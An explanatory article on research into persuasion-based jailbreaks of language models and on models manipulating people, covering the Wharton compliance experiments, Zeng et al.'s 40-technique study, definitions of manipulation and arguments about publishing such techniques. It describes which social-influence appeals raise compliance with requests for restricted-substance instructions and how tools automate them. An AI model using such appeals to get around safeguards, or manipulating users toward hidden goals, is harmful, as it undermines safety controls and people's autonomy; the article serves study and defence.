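# Safety boundaries for adversarial research on persuasion and manipulation in language models

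## What is adversarial persuasion research, and what can a boundary govern?

Adversarial persuasion research studies how people use social influence to make language models break their rules, and how language models use it on people. (A language model is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) The field borrows from computer security, where researchers attack systems in order to fix them, and from social psychology, where researchers have studied for decades how people get one another to agree to things. It also inherits a difficulty from each field, since publishing an attack can help attackers and an experiment on influence has to influence someone.

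### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model first learns by predicting text in an enormous body of human writing. It will then continue almost any text, whether a recipe or a threat. Developers train it further using people's ratings of its answers, which makes the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. These include refusals, in which the model declines a request that the developer's rules forbid. Because refusal is a learned tendency, the same model can decline a request in one conversation and answer it in the next. Developers therefore add other safeguards, usually filters that check what users send to a released model and what the model sends back, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes.

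A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks use code or garbled text, while persuasion-based attacks use ordinary social influence, such as an appeal to authority. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) listed persuasion techniques from the social science literature and tried them on models. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks meant to help detect them, counts forty techniques on that list and treats persuasion as one of several families of attack.

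Researchers have not settled why flattery or rank sways language models. *Guarding the Guardrails* attributes this to training on human dialogue, from which models learn patterns of social influence along with grammar. Researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, whose experiments are discussed below, speculate that the cause is both this training and the fact that human raters tend to reward cooperative answers.

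Adversarial persuasion became a concern outside research labs in 2026. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's magazine, reported that the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to pull its Fable and Mythos models over fears that users could coax them into revealing security flaws in software.

### People persuading models, and models persuading people

When people try to persuade a model, the test subject is software and the usual measure is a compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the model does what the tester asked. The test itself need not hurt anyone, and any harm would come later, to people affected by the model's answer.

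When a study tests whether a model can persuade people, its participants are the ones at risk. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes what is probably the largest public experiment of this kind. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and attitudes moved by about 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a control group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured behavior as well as opinions. It asked 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India about public policy, finance and health, and also asked them to commit money in line with the view they ended up with.

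Researchers mostly publish the two lines of work separately, but refusals matter to both. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight ways of measuring how persuasive a model is. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of reasoned argument and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Some of the more capable models decline manipulation tasks, openly or by quietly doing something else, so their scores partly measure willingness, and Fable 5.1's low scores do not show that it would manipulate badly. On one manipulation test, which involved arguing for a false claim, the ranking followed general capability once the researchers counted only the attempts in which a model argued as asked. Anyone who wants to know what a model could do to people, rather than what it will do when asked, therefore has to deal with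 its refusals first, which can turn a study in the second line of work into a study in the first.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Simon's plain distinction is that persuasion changes minds by offering reasons people can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them instead. This is enough for many purposes, but a rule about research needs a distinction that is easier to test.

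The definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) are a common starting point. The paper defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion and manipulation but excludes coercion and exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances). Some writers use "persuasion" more broadly, for every form of influence, including threats, while others use it only for giving reasons.

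A model's output counts as rational persuasion if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and does so by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It counts as manipulative if it is likely to have the same sort of effect but

- works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, and
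- does this in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's own decision-making.

Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. A manipulator can also play on someone's emotions without saying anything untrue.

Two years later, Akbulut and colleagues kept this scheme but specified that manipulation *deliberately* gets round a person's capacity to reason. It is hard to establish whether a language model does something deliberately, and the experimenters partly avoided the problem by supplying the purpose themselves. In one condition they gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive. The European Union's AI Act also considers the result of the influence, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot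 could therefore manipulate someone by the researchers' definition without violating the Act's prohibition.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. They write that many real conversations contain elements of both.

Philosophers have not produced a sharper line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most of the competing accounts into three families and finds problems with all three. On the first view, manipulation bypasses reason, typically because the influence is hidden. But people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are obvious. Broadening the account to cover any non-rational influence would include too much,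 such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. On the second view, manipulation is trickery, an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, emotion or reason. That fits Iago's treatment of Othello very well but nagging badly. The third view treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, which accounts for nagging, but most of its defenders claim only that *some* manipulation works this way. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the cases but doesn't explain what they have in common.

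The debate shows no sign of ending. The philosophy paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential one but rejects it. In computer science, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes only the cautious claim that manipulation *often* works covertly.

The choice of account would affect which experiments get approved. Suppose an ethics board, the committee that approves research on people before it starts, allowed experiments in persuasion but forbade experiments in manipulation. A chatbot that openly nagged participants would be allowed under the hidden-influence account but forbidden under the pressure account. Selective truth-telling is also hard to classify. In the Google DeepMind experiments, every participant got one-sided information, including those in the control group, who read cards and never spoke to a model. Reasonable boards could disagree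 about whether a one-sided set of true facts manipulates anybody.

Some researchers don't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, treats them as a single risk and counts a significant shift of opinion, in a person or another model, as success. By that measure, a model that changes minds with good evidence scores as badly as one that lies. The jailbreak literature uses the word "persuasion" loosely. *Guarding the Guardrails* classes invented authorities and outright coercion as persuasion, though El-Sayed and colleagues would call the same tactics manipulation or worse if someone used them on a person. The term "persuasion-based attack" therefore doesn't indicate whether the method is fair.

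### The technique and the answer

Language models tend to decline when a user asks to be insulted, because their training discourages insults, even though the request can hardly hurt anyone. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the Wharton group's pilot study, tested whether persuasion makes a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, more likely to comply. The team used seven principles of influence from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of its members. For each principle, they wrote one version of the request that used it and a matched version that did not, and compared how often the model complied. They also tested the principles on a request for instructions on making restricted substances, which developers have a much better reason to forbid.

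An appeal to authority is the same kind of move in both cases, but the model returns a mild insult in one and instructions that somebody might follow in the other. A research boundary might rest on this distinction between persuasion techniques and harmful content. A technique is a way of asking that a person can attach to any number of requests, and harmful content is the answer to one of them. If the two can be separated, researchers could study and describe techniques fairly freely, as long as they kept dangerous answers out of their experiments or at least out of print. Asking for an insult would then serve as a proxy request, a low-stakes stand-in for a request that nobody wants a model to answer.

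El-Sayed and colleagues drew a similar line when they set the scope of their paper. They included text that a person could use word for word to persuade someone else, such as a ready-made campaign message. They excluded general information about which persuasive strategies exist, and even about how to manipulate people. They did not test whether this information is harmless, and their argument does not depend on that.

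The distinction between technique and content has obvious weaknesses. A technique that works on the insult may also work on a dangerous request, and the insult would be of little scientific interest if it never did. There is also middle ground between a general description ("people defer to experts") and a forbidden answer, above all the finished attack, which is a complete prompt that applies a particular technique to a particular request. The prompt contains no dangerous information, but a reader who pastes it into a chatbot may get some. The distinction applies differently when models persuade people, because the persuasive message is itself the model's output. In that case, a description of how fear affects voters is a technique, while a thousand frightening messages ready to send are content.

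### Five decisions

"Where is the boundary?" sounds like one question. In practice a research team, or whoever oversees it, has at least five things to decide.

1. *Which requests to test.* The Wharton pilot included the insult. For the larger follow-up, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, dropped it and drew all their requests from official lists of regulated substances. They tried out every candidate beforehand and kept to the range in which models neither always refused nor always complied, since a technique cannot show an effect on a request that a model never refuses. That makes for a better measurement and a riskier set of questions.

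2. *Whom to expose.* Research on people needs participants, and Akbulut and colleagues recruited theirs through online platforms for paid piecework, under the supervision of a company ethics committee that independent academics chair. They designed the study to risk only low-level harm, on the ground that no experimenter can defend causing the real thing. Research on models exposes people too, if fewer of them. In the Wharton follow-up a language model graded the answers, but two human raters had to read some of them to check the grading.

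3. *What outputs to keep.* Every successful attack leaves behind an answer that the developer did not want the model to give. The follow-up ran to 126,000 conversations. A compliance rate needs only a score for each, so a team could in principle record the scores and delete the text. Nobody could then check the scoring.

4. *What to publish.* A team can print the names of its techniques, its exact prompts, its success rates, the models' answers, or any mixture of these. The Wharton group's public summary of the follow-up shows sample prompts but cuts most of the compliant answers short, with a note in brackets where the detail would have been. Akbulut and colleagues described their testing protocols and made the relevant materials public.

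5. *Who gets access to the rest.* Material that a team keeps out of the paper need not stay in a drawer. Gated release means giving data or tools only to applicants who have passed a check or accepted terms of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that some developers already restrict certain products in cybersecurity and biology to organisations they have vetted.

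The distinction between technique and content is most useful for decisions about requests, outputs and publication, where a team can often work with the way of asking while avoiding the dangerous answer. It helps little in deciding whom to expose, because a participant who leaves a study believing something false has a complaint against the researchers even if the text of the conversation would look harmless to a reader.

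## How much does persuasion weaken a model's refusals?

Persuasion makes language models more likely to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. In published tests, the effect ranges from zero to more than 90 percentage points, depending on the model, the request and small details of the wording.

### The 2024 experiments

The first large test appeared in January 2024. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* reports two experiments, and its headline figure of 92% comes from the second.

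The first experiment used three requests from each of 14 categories of use forbidden by OpenAI's policies. A language model rewrote every request 20 times with each of 40 persuasion techniques, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5, the only model tested, refused the plain requests but answered some of the persuasive versions in all 14 categories. It answered persuasive requests about fraud and other illegal activity most often, and those involving hatred or violence less often. The most effective techniques worked more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats were generally ineffective. The best technique varied with the category, so a developer could not fix the problem by blocking one or two of them.

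The second experiment tested 50 requests on five models. Within ten trials, persuasion overcame the refusals of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 92% to 94% of the requests. But each trial meant trying the techniques one by one until something worked, so ten trials allowed up to 400 attempts at each request. If each attempt had only a 0.63% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.0063)^400, or about 92%. A typical attempt probably did better than that, because the real attempts were not independent and GPT-4 had already complied with 88% of the requests after three trials. Still, the 92% measures how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, and is a poor guide to how much any single appeal changes the outcome.

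The same method had no success on two Claude models in three trials. The paper suggests that Anthropic's use of AI feedback during training may be the reason, but does not test this. The other attacks tested on Claude succeeded at most 4% of the time, so the models seem to have been hard to jailbreak in general rather than especially resistant to persuasion.

All five models date from 2023, and their developers have since replaced them. A rewritten request also differs from the plain one in length, tone and content as well as in persuasion, and any of these might explain why it succeeds. Repeating the experiments on newer models would not fix this problem.

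### A controlled comparison

The Wharton follow-up, published in *PNAS* in May 2026, again paired every persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. Meincke and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, so the models worked through each request before answering. Every prompt asked for help making one of six regulated substances. The three models, six substances, seven persuasion principles and two versions of each prompt made 252 combinations, and the team ran each one 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

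The models complied in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of the persuasive ones. Compliance rose for all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The table gives the rates for each principle, along with the increases found in the group's 2025 pilot.

| Principle | What it relies on | Control | With the principle | Increase (points) | Increase in the pilot (points) |
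|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to experts and officials | 25% | 35% | 10 | 66 |
| Commitment | People try to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to | 47% | 83% | 36 | 90 |
| Liking | People help those they like | 19% | 26% | 7 | 11 |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | 24% | 31% | 7 | 9 |
| Scarcity | People value what is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 | 51 |
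| Social proof | People do what others like them do | 57% | 76% | 19 | 11 |
| Unity | People favour members of their own group | 23% | 45% | 22 | 35 |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 | 39 |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the total effect, and without it the average increase is about 12 points. Its control is also the least convincing. An appeal to commitment begins with a smaller request, so the model had already answered a related question in the persuasive conversations but not in the controls. The model may just have continued the pattern of the conversation, which need not resemble a person's wish to be consistent.

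The control rates also vary widely, from 19% to 57%. The models and substances were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the rest of the wording. That wording moved compliance by as much as 38 points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. The spread was even wider in the pilot, where compliance with control prompts for a single substance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%.

Meincke and colleagues produced the 126,000 conversations by writing one pair of prompts for each principle and running it many times. That provides plenty of evidence about those prompts, but much less about authority or flattery in general, since another way of invoking an expert might work far better or worse. The significance tests don't cover this uncertainty. Each pairing of a model with a principle had about 3,000 persuasive conversations and 3,000 controls, enough to make even a three-point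 increase significant. The team warns against treating the results as a ranking of the principles.

### Scoring the answers

A compliance rate also depends on what counts as compliance. In the pilot, a language model gave each answer a yes or a no. Newer models often hedge, so for the follow-up the team switched to three levels:

- no compliance, when the model refused;
- partial compliance, when it named ingredients but withheld key details such as quantities;
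- full compliance, when it gave a substantive procedure with specific figures.

In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, a news report on the study, Dolan (2026) writes that human raters checked the language model's scores on a random sample of 70 conversations, and that the human and machine scores matched very closely. That slightly overstates the agreement, since the correlation was about 0.73, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With only 70 conversations, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show whether the machine was consistently too lenient. However, leniency would probably have affected both versions of a prompt, so it would distort the two compliance rates more than the gap between them.

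A bigger problem is that, by Dolan's account, the two headline rates include every conversation in which a model complied "in some capacity", so a vague answer counts as much as a complete one. The public summary by Meincke and colleagues does not give separate rates for vague and complete answers. Persuasion may mostly have turned refusals into vague answers. It may also have turned vague answers into complete ones, which the headline rates would not show.

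In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. Under this stricter rule, many of the Wharton group's partial answers would probably have counted as refusals. This difference alone makes the two papers' success rates impossible to compare. Neither paper's scoring rule requires the instructions to be correct.

### Points, ratios and odds

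The effect can look large or modest depending on how it is expressed. Success rates were 35.3% for the control prompts and 51.3% for the persuasive prompts, a difference of 16 percentage points. The persuasive prompts therefore succeeded 1.45 times as often. The odds of success, which are successes divided by failures, were 0.55 (35.3/64.7) for the controls and 1.05 (51.3/48.7) for the persuasive prompts, or about 1.93 times as high.

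Knowledge at Wharton gives the two rates correctly but then says that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds". The pooled rates give an odds ratio just under 2. The magazine does not explain its figure, but it could plausibly come from an adjusted calculation, because pooling groups with very different starting compliance rates tends to pull the odds ratio towards 1. Calculating the ratio separately for each principle in the table and taking the geometric mean gives about 2.1, and adjusting for differences between models and substances would probably raise it further. In the pilot, the pooled rates give an odds ratio of 5.15, while the adjusted estimate of Meincke and colleagues was 5.25. Readers who take "double the odds" to mean "twice as likely" will overestimate the effect.

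The article also highlights a case where an appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance on one substance from 6% to 66%, but the average increase for unity was 22 percentage points.

### Requests that models always refuse

The Wharton group tested only substances that models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so the 35.3% and 51.3% figures depend on that selection and don't describe how models handle dangerous requests in general. The study also can't show what persuasion does to requests that a model always refuses, which presumably is how developers want models to treat the most dangerous ones.

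In a smaller experiment, Meincke and colleagues repeated the pilot on GPT-4o, a larger model than the pilot's GPT-4o mini, with four insults and three substances. This made 49 combinations of a request and a persuasion principle. In 12 of them, GPT-4o always complied without persuasion, so persuasion could not raise compliance. In another 10, it never complied, with or without persuasion. In the remaining 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33% with persuasion. If the other 22 count as no change, the average increase over all 49 is just under 6 percentage points.

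Most of that increase came from the insults. The paper's regression estimates show that, in the combinations where compliance had room to change, persuasion raised compliance with requests for insults from about 1% to 16%. Compliance with the more serious requests, those about substances, rose only from 67% to 69%, though the team had developed the prompts for a different model than GPT-4o.

### Are newer models harder to persuade?

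In the pilot's 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%, an increase of 39 percentage points. The increase in the follow-up a year later was 16 points, but this doesn't necessarily mean that models had become more than twice as resistant.

Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the pilot's model, which was smaller and did not reason before answering, and partly to the pilot's insult request, which was easier. The second explanation does not fit the pilot's results, because compliance rose by 39 points for the insult and by 38 for the substance.

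Changing the requests alone accounted for nearly half the difference between the pilot and the follow-up. When the team tried three more insults and two more substances on the same model, the average increase was 28 points.

The prompts also changed between the pilot and the follow-up. Two of the researchers told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they "rebel against it" and compliance drops sharply. The team saw some of this in the models' written reasoning, which occasionally mentioned that the user was flattering the model. They therefore made their appeals subtler, so the follow-up tested newer models with better attacks. With the old prompts, compliance might have fallen much more since the pilot. The pilot's prompts were not a neutral sample either, because Meincke and colleagues had adjusted them for each principle to keep compliance away from 0% and 100%. They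 fairly described their result as an "existence proof".

The effect of authority fell from 66 points to 10, but that of social proof rose from 11 to 19, which a general increase in resistance would not explain. Newer models are probably better at resisting crude appeals, but the drop from 39 points to 16 does not measure how much better. The follow-up also did not include any of the three developers' largest models.

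Reasoning may not be what protects them. Every model in the follow-up had reasoning switched on, so the study can't show whether it made a difference. *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* compares some models with and without reasoning, but on illicit requests that involved no persuasion. In the American legal setting, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of safe responses from 58% to 68% but lowered Qwen 3's from 50% to 44%.

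### Differences between models

The models in the same tests differed widely even without persuasion. In the American setting, the share of safe responses ranged from 25% for Magistral to 85% for Llama 3.1. Someone seeking a forbidden answer could therefore gain far more by switching models than by using persuasion, which added 16 points in the Wharton follow-up.

Models also differ in which appeals affect them most. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 520 harmful requests. Another language model rewrote each request according to the same seven principles. Scarcity drew the most informative harmful answers from three of the models, authority from two and unity from DeepSeek-R1. On Llama 3, authority came last.

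Persuasion raised the success rate on all six models, but it also got more attempts. A request counted as a success if any of its seven persuasive versions worked, while the plain request was tried only once. DeepSeek-R1 answered 21% of the plain requests. At that rate, seven independent attempts could succeed on as many as 81% of requests, more than the 66% that persuasion achieved, so repetition might explain the whole increase. Repetition can't explain the result for Phi-4, which answered 0.8% of the plain requests. Seven attempts at that rate could have reached only about 5%, and persuasion reached 29%.

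The paper reports gains of 56% to 97%, which Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam calculated by dividing each increase in success rate by the higher of the two rates. This method can never give more than 100%. By the usual method, Phi-4's success rate rose 38-fold. But getting past a refusal often produced little harmful information. Persuasion worked on 46% of requests to Llama 3, but its answers to the persuasive prompts averaged only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful information.

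In these tests, an automated method called PAIR, in which one model revises its prompts after seeing another model's answers, did better than persuasion on five of the six models. In the 2024 experiments, persuasion had done better than PAIR on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two papers compared the methods differently, and the number of attempts each method gets probably affects which one does better.

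The principles are also hard to compare across studies because the same name can cover different kinds of prompts. Commitment had the largest effect in both Wharton studies, but Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam found that it ranked fifth or sixth out of seven on every model. Their prompts were single rewritten messages, which could only allude to a commitment, whereas the Wharton conversations included an earlier exchange. For social proof, the Wharton researchers told Dolan that a survey of people could sway a model while a survey of AI systems had no effect, but the pilot's social proof prompts referred to other AI systems and compliance rose by 11 points.

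Appeals to authority may also have less effect when a model wasn't refusing to begin with. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a test of whether 20 models accepted false medical information across more than 3.4 million prompts. They accepted it in 31.7% of responses to neutral prompts and 34.6% when the prompt appealed to authority. The setting of the false claim made a much larger difference, with models accepting false recommendations in clinical records far more often than misinformation presented as social media posts.

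## Is a persuasion technique less dangerous to publish than harmful content?

Publishing a persuasion technique is usually less dangerous than publishing instructions for causing serious harm. People already know most of the techniques, and using one takes some skill. A technique is also useless unless a model supplies the answer, and developers can try to fix the weakness it exploits. But each reason has exceptions, and a technique that works on enough subjects could do more harm than a single dangerous text.

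### What a publication adds

The right comparison is between marginal risks, meaning the harm each publication adds beyond what people could already do without it. Reprinting even a very dangerous recipe adds almost no risk if anyone can already find it in a web search.

Much of the thinking about marginal risk comes from the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined the marginal risk of these models as the increase in intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already allow. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. An analyst

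1. specifies the threat,
2. estimates the risk that exists without the release,
3. examines existing defences,
4. presents evidence of the added risk,
5. judges how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and
6. states the assumptions and uncertainties.

The same steps would work for a paper about a jailbreak, but researchers rarely take them. Kapoor and colleagues looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams and disinformation, and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk. Two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with what was already available.

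The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its usual vocabulary for dangerous knowledge. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, classified the ways in which true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his categories are useful here:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. A well-prepared person may be able to work those out, and sometimes it helps just to know that a thing is possible.
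- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out something that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and a publication can show which are worth trying.

In Bostrom's typology of information hazards, harmful instructions are a data hazard, a persuasion technique is at most an idea hazard, and a table of success rates creates an attention hazard. A finished attack prompt is closer to data, because the reader has nothing left to work out. The typology does not rank these categories. One of Bostrom's examples of an idea hazard is the thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, so calling a technique an idea does not make it safe. His definition also covers only true information, so it excludes some harmful content, such as a batch of false messages written to frighten voters.

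Publication can also help people trying to prevent harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed a way to judge whether it helps these defenders more than it helps attackers. The benefit to attackers depends mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

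They were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions for months because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics pointed to computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the vendor time to fix them. Two master's students at Brown University released their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

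Shevlane and Dafoe argued that software is an unusually favourable case for publishing flaws. Vendors can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Nuclear engineering is at the other extreme, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect against a nuclear attack. A model's weakness to persuasion is somewhere in between, because the developer can change the model centrally, as a software vendor would, but may not be able to remove the weakness.

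### Techniques that people already know

Meincke and colleagues describe the tactics they tested as "universally known". Zeng and colleagues likewise took the 40 techniques in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) from existing social science, and they pointed out that a Reddit user had already got past a chatbot's refusal with an emotional appeal.

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards weaken over a conversation, relied heavily on this argument. Its author did not notify the three affected developers before publishing, reasoning that the general framings that had worked were widely known and revealed no new technical flaw. The author still withheld the exact prompts, which might give attackers "operational uplift". These two decisions are consistent only if most of the danger comes from the exact wording.

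The obvious objection is that psychology textbooks cover what works on people, not whether a language model also defers to experts or which appeals work best on which model. The 2024 experiments showed both, and nobody could have looked up the results beforehand. Publishing them is a clear attention hazard. Bostrom observes that the more closely defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

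A ranking of persuasion techniques is probably not much use to an attacker, because the order changes from study to study and the exact wording can matter more than the technique. Rankings also go out of date when developers replace their models. A tested prompt saves an attacker more work than the name of a technique, and a researcher can publish the name without the prompt.

Keeping the names secret could also backfire. Bostrom notes that trying to suppress an idea can make it seem valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

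Prior availability is a weaker defence when the earlier source is another jailbreak paper. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) justified publishing new jailbreaks partly on the grounds that they were no more powerful than the other jailbreaks, uncensored models and further training that people could already use to get round safeguards. That may well have been true, but the next paper can cite this one as part of what already exists, and so on. Attackers can end up with far more to work with than they had at the start, even though each paper added only a little.

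AI developers face the same problem when they assess new models. They often measure risk against a baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that their baselines differ and include human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the riskiest models already available. With the second kind, every new model can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this a "boiling frog" effect, though it considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general.

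Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They would not let researchers excuse a publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that the existing literature makes their own contribution small. This rule undermines the argument from earlier jailbreak papers, because the field could have decided not to publish those. It weakens the argument from common knowledge much less, because people would know about flattery whatever the field decided.

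### A technique needs a model that can answer

Unlike a harmful text, which is useful on its own, a persuasion technique is useful only if the model can and does give an accurate answer and the developer's filters let that answer through.

Accuracy is hard to measure because few researchers can judge dangerous instructions, and those who can have good reasons not to test them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as grade-school mathematics problems. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that it loses:

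jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

The calculation counts only questions that the model answered. If a model normally gets 90% of them right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

The jailbreak tax, the drop in a model's accuracy after a jailbreak, ranged from almost nothing to 92% across the eight methods tested. Methods that substantially rewrote the instructions, including PAIR, had some of the highest taxes. PAIR is also the closest of the eight to persuasion, since it uses emotional manipulation along with role play and fictional scenarios. An attacker who gets past a refusal can therefore still end up with a wrong answer.

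This protection seems to be disappearing. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. They recommend that developers stop relying on this loss when they argue that a model is safe.

Both studies compare a model with itself, so neither shows whether a jailbroken answer is as good as an expert's text. A weak model may lose no accuracy when jailbroken and still give no useful answers. Zeng and colleagues left open whether the answers in their experiments were truly harmful, partly because people can also search the web for such information.

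The main objection to this defence is that a recipe covers one subject, while people can try a technique on anything the model knows. In the 2024 experiments, persuasion worked to some extent in all 14 categories, and Meincke and colleagues found that it raised compliance whether the model's initial compliance rate for a substance was high or low. The potential harm also grows as models improve, even if nobody publishes anything more. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with strong reasoning, and argues that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks.

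But a persuasion technique doesn't work equally well on every request. In some of the Wharton team's tests, GPT-4o refused every time, with or without persuasion. If developers could make their models refuse the most dangerous requests every time, a technique would work only on milder ones. The main Wharton study left out the most dangerous requests, so it cannot show whether persuasion is limited in this way.

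*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* offers a different reassurance. It argues that language models could not yet carry out harmful instructions in extremely harmful ways, so researchers should find the weaknesses while mistakes still did little harm. That was a reason to work quickly in April 2025, but it becomes less convincing as models become more capable, and a paper published on that reasoning stays public.

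### Skill, and tools that replace it

Zeng and colleagues argue that persuasion is hard for most people, so a list of techniques would not enable millions of users to write successful attacks. Meincke and colleagues say that the tactics require no special expertise. These claims are compatible, because it takes skill to turn thousands of different requests into good persuasive prompts, but very little to try one familiar appeal on one request. That may be enough for someone who wants a single forbidden answer, since they only have to succeed once.

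Tools can also replace the skill needed to apply a technique. The language model that reworded the requests in the 2024 experiments needed only a small set of training examples, all based on a single request, yet it could reword others. It applied the intended technique correctly in 92.9% of its prompts. A user would only have had to type the plain request. The team kept this model private, but Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam later used a language model for the same purpose, so the approach was evidently not hard to repeat.

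Who benefits from a publication depends on what it contains. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that knowledge most helps people who can use it but could not have discovered it, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight is most useful to experts who could not quite reach it themselves. Code is more useful to people with less expertise, and a trained model is more useful to people who could not afford to train one.

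Describing a persuasion technique in words probably enables few new people to use it, since anyone who can write a convincing appeal to authority, for example, has probably already thought of doing so. A finished tool enables anyone who can type. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of models' resistance to jailbreaks, similarly suggests deciding what to disclose by whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

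The skill needed to apply a technique is a good reason to treat techniques and tools differently, but not to treat techniques as harmless. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that when a paper is published without code, others often do further work that makes its findings easier to apply. Someone may build and share the tool that the original researchers withheld.

### Fixing the weakness

Nobody can withdraw harmful instructions once they are published, but a developer can respond to a published technique by changing the model or its filters. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the technique may then stop working for everyone at once. Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about their results before publishing and thought the prompts might no longer work as a result.

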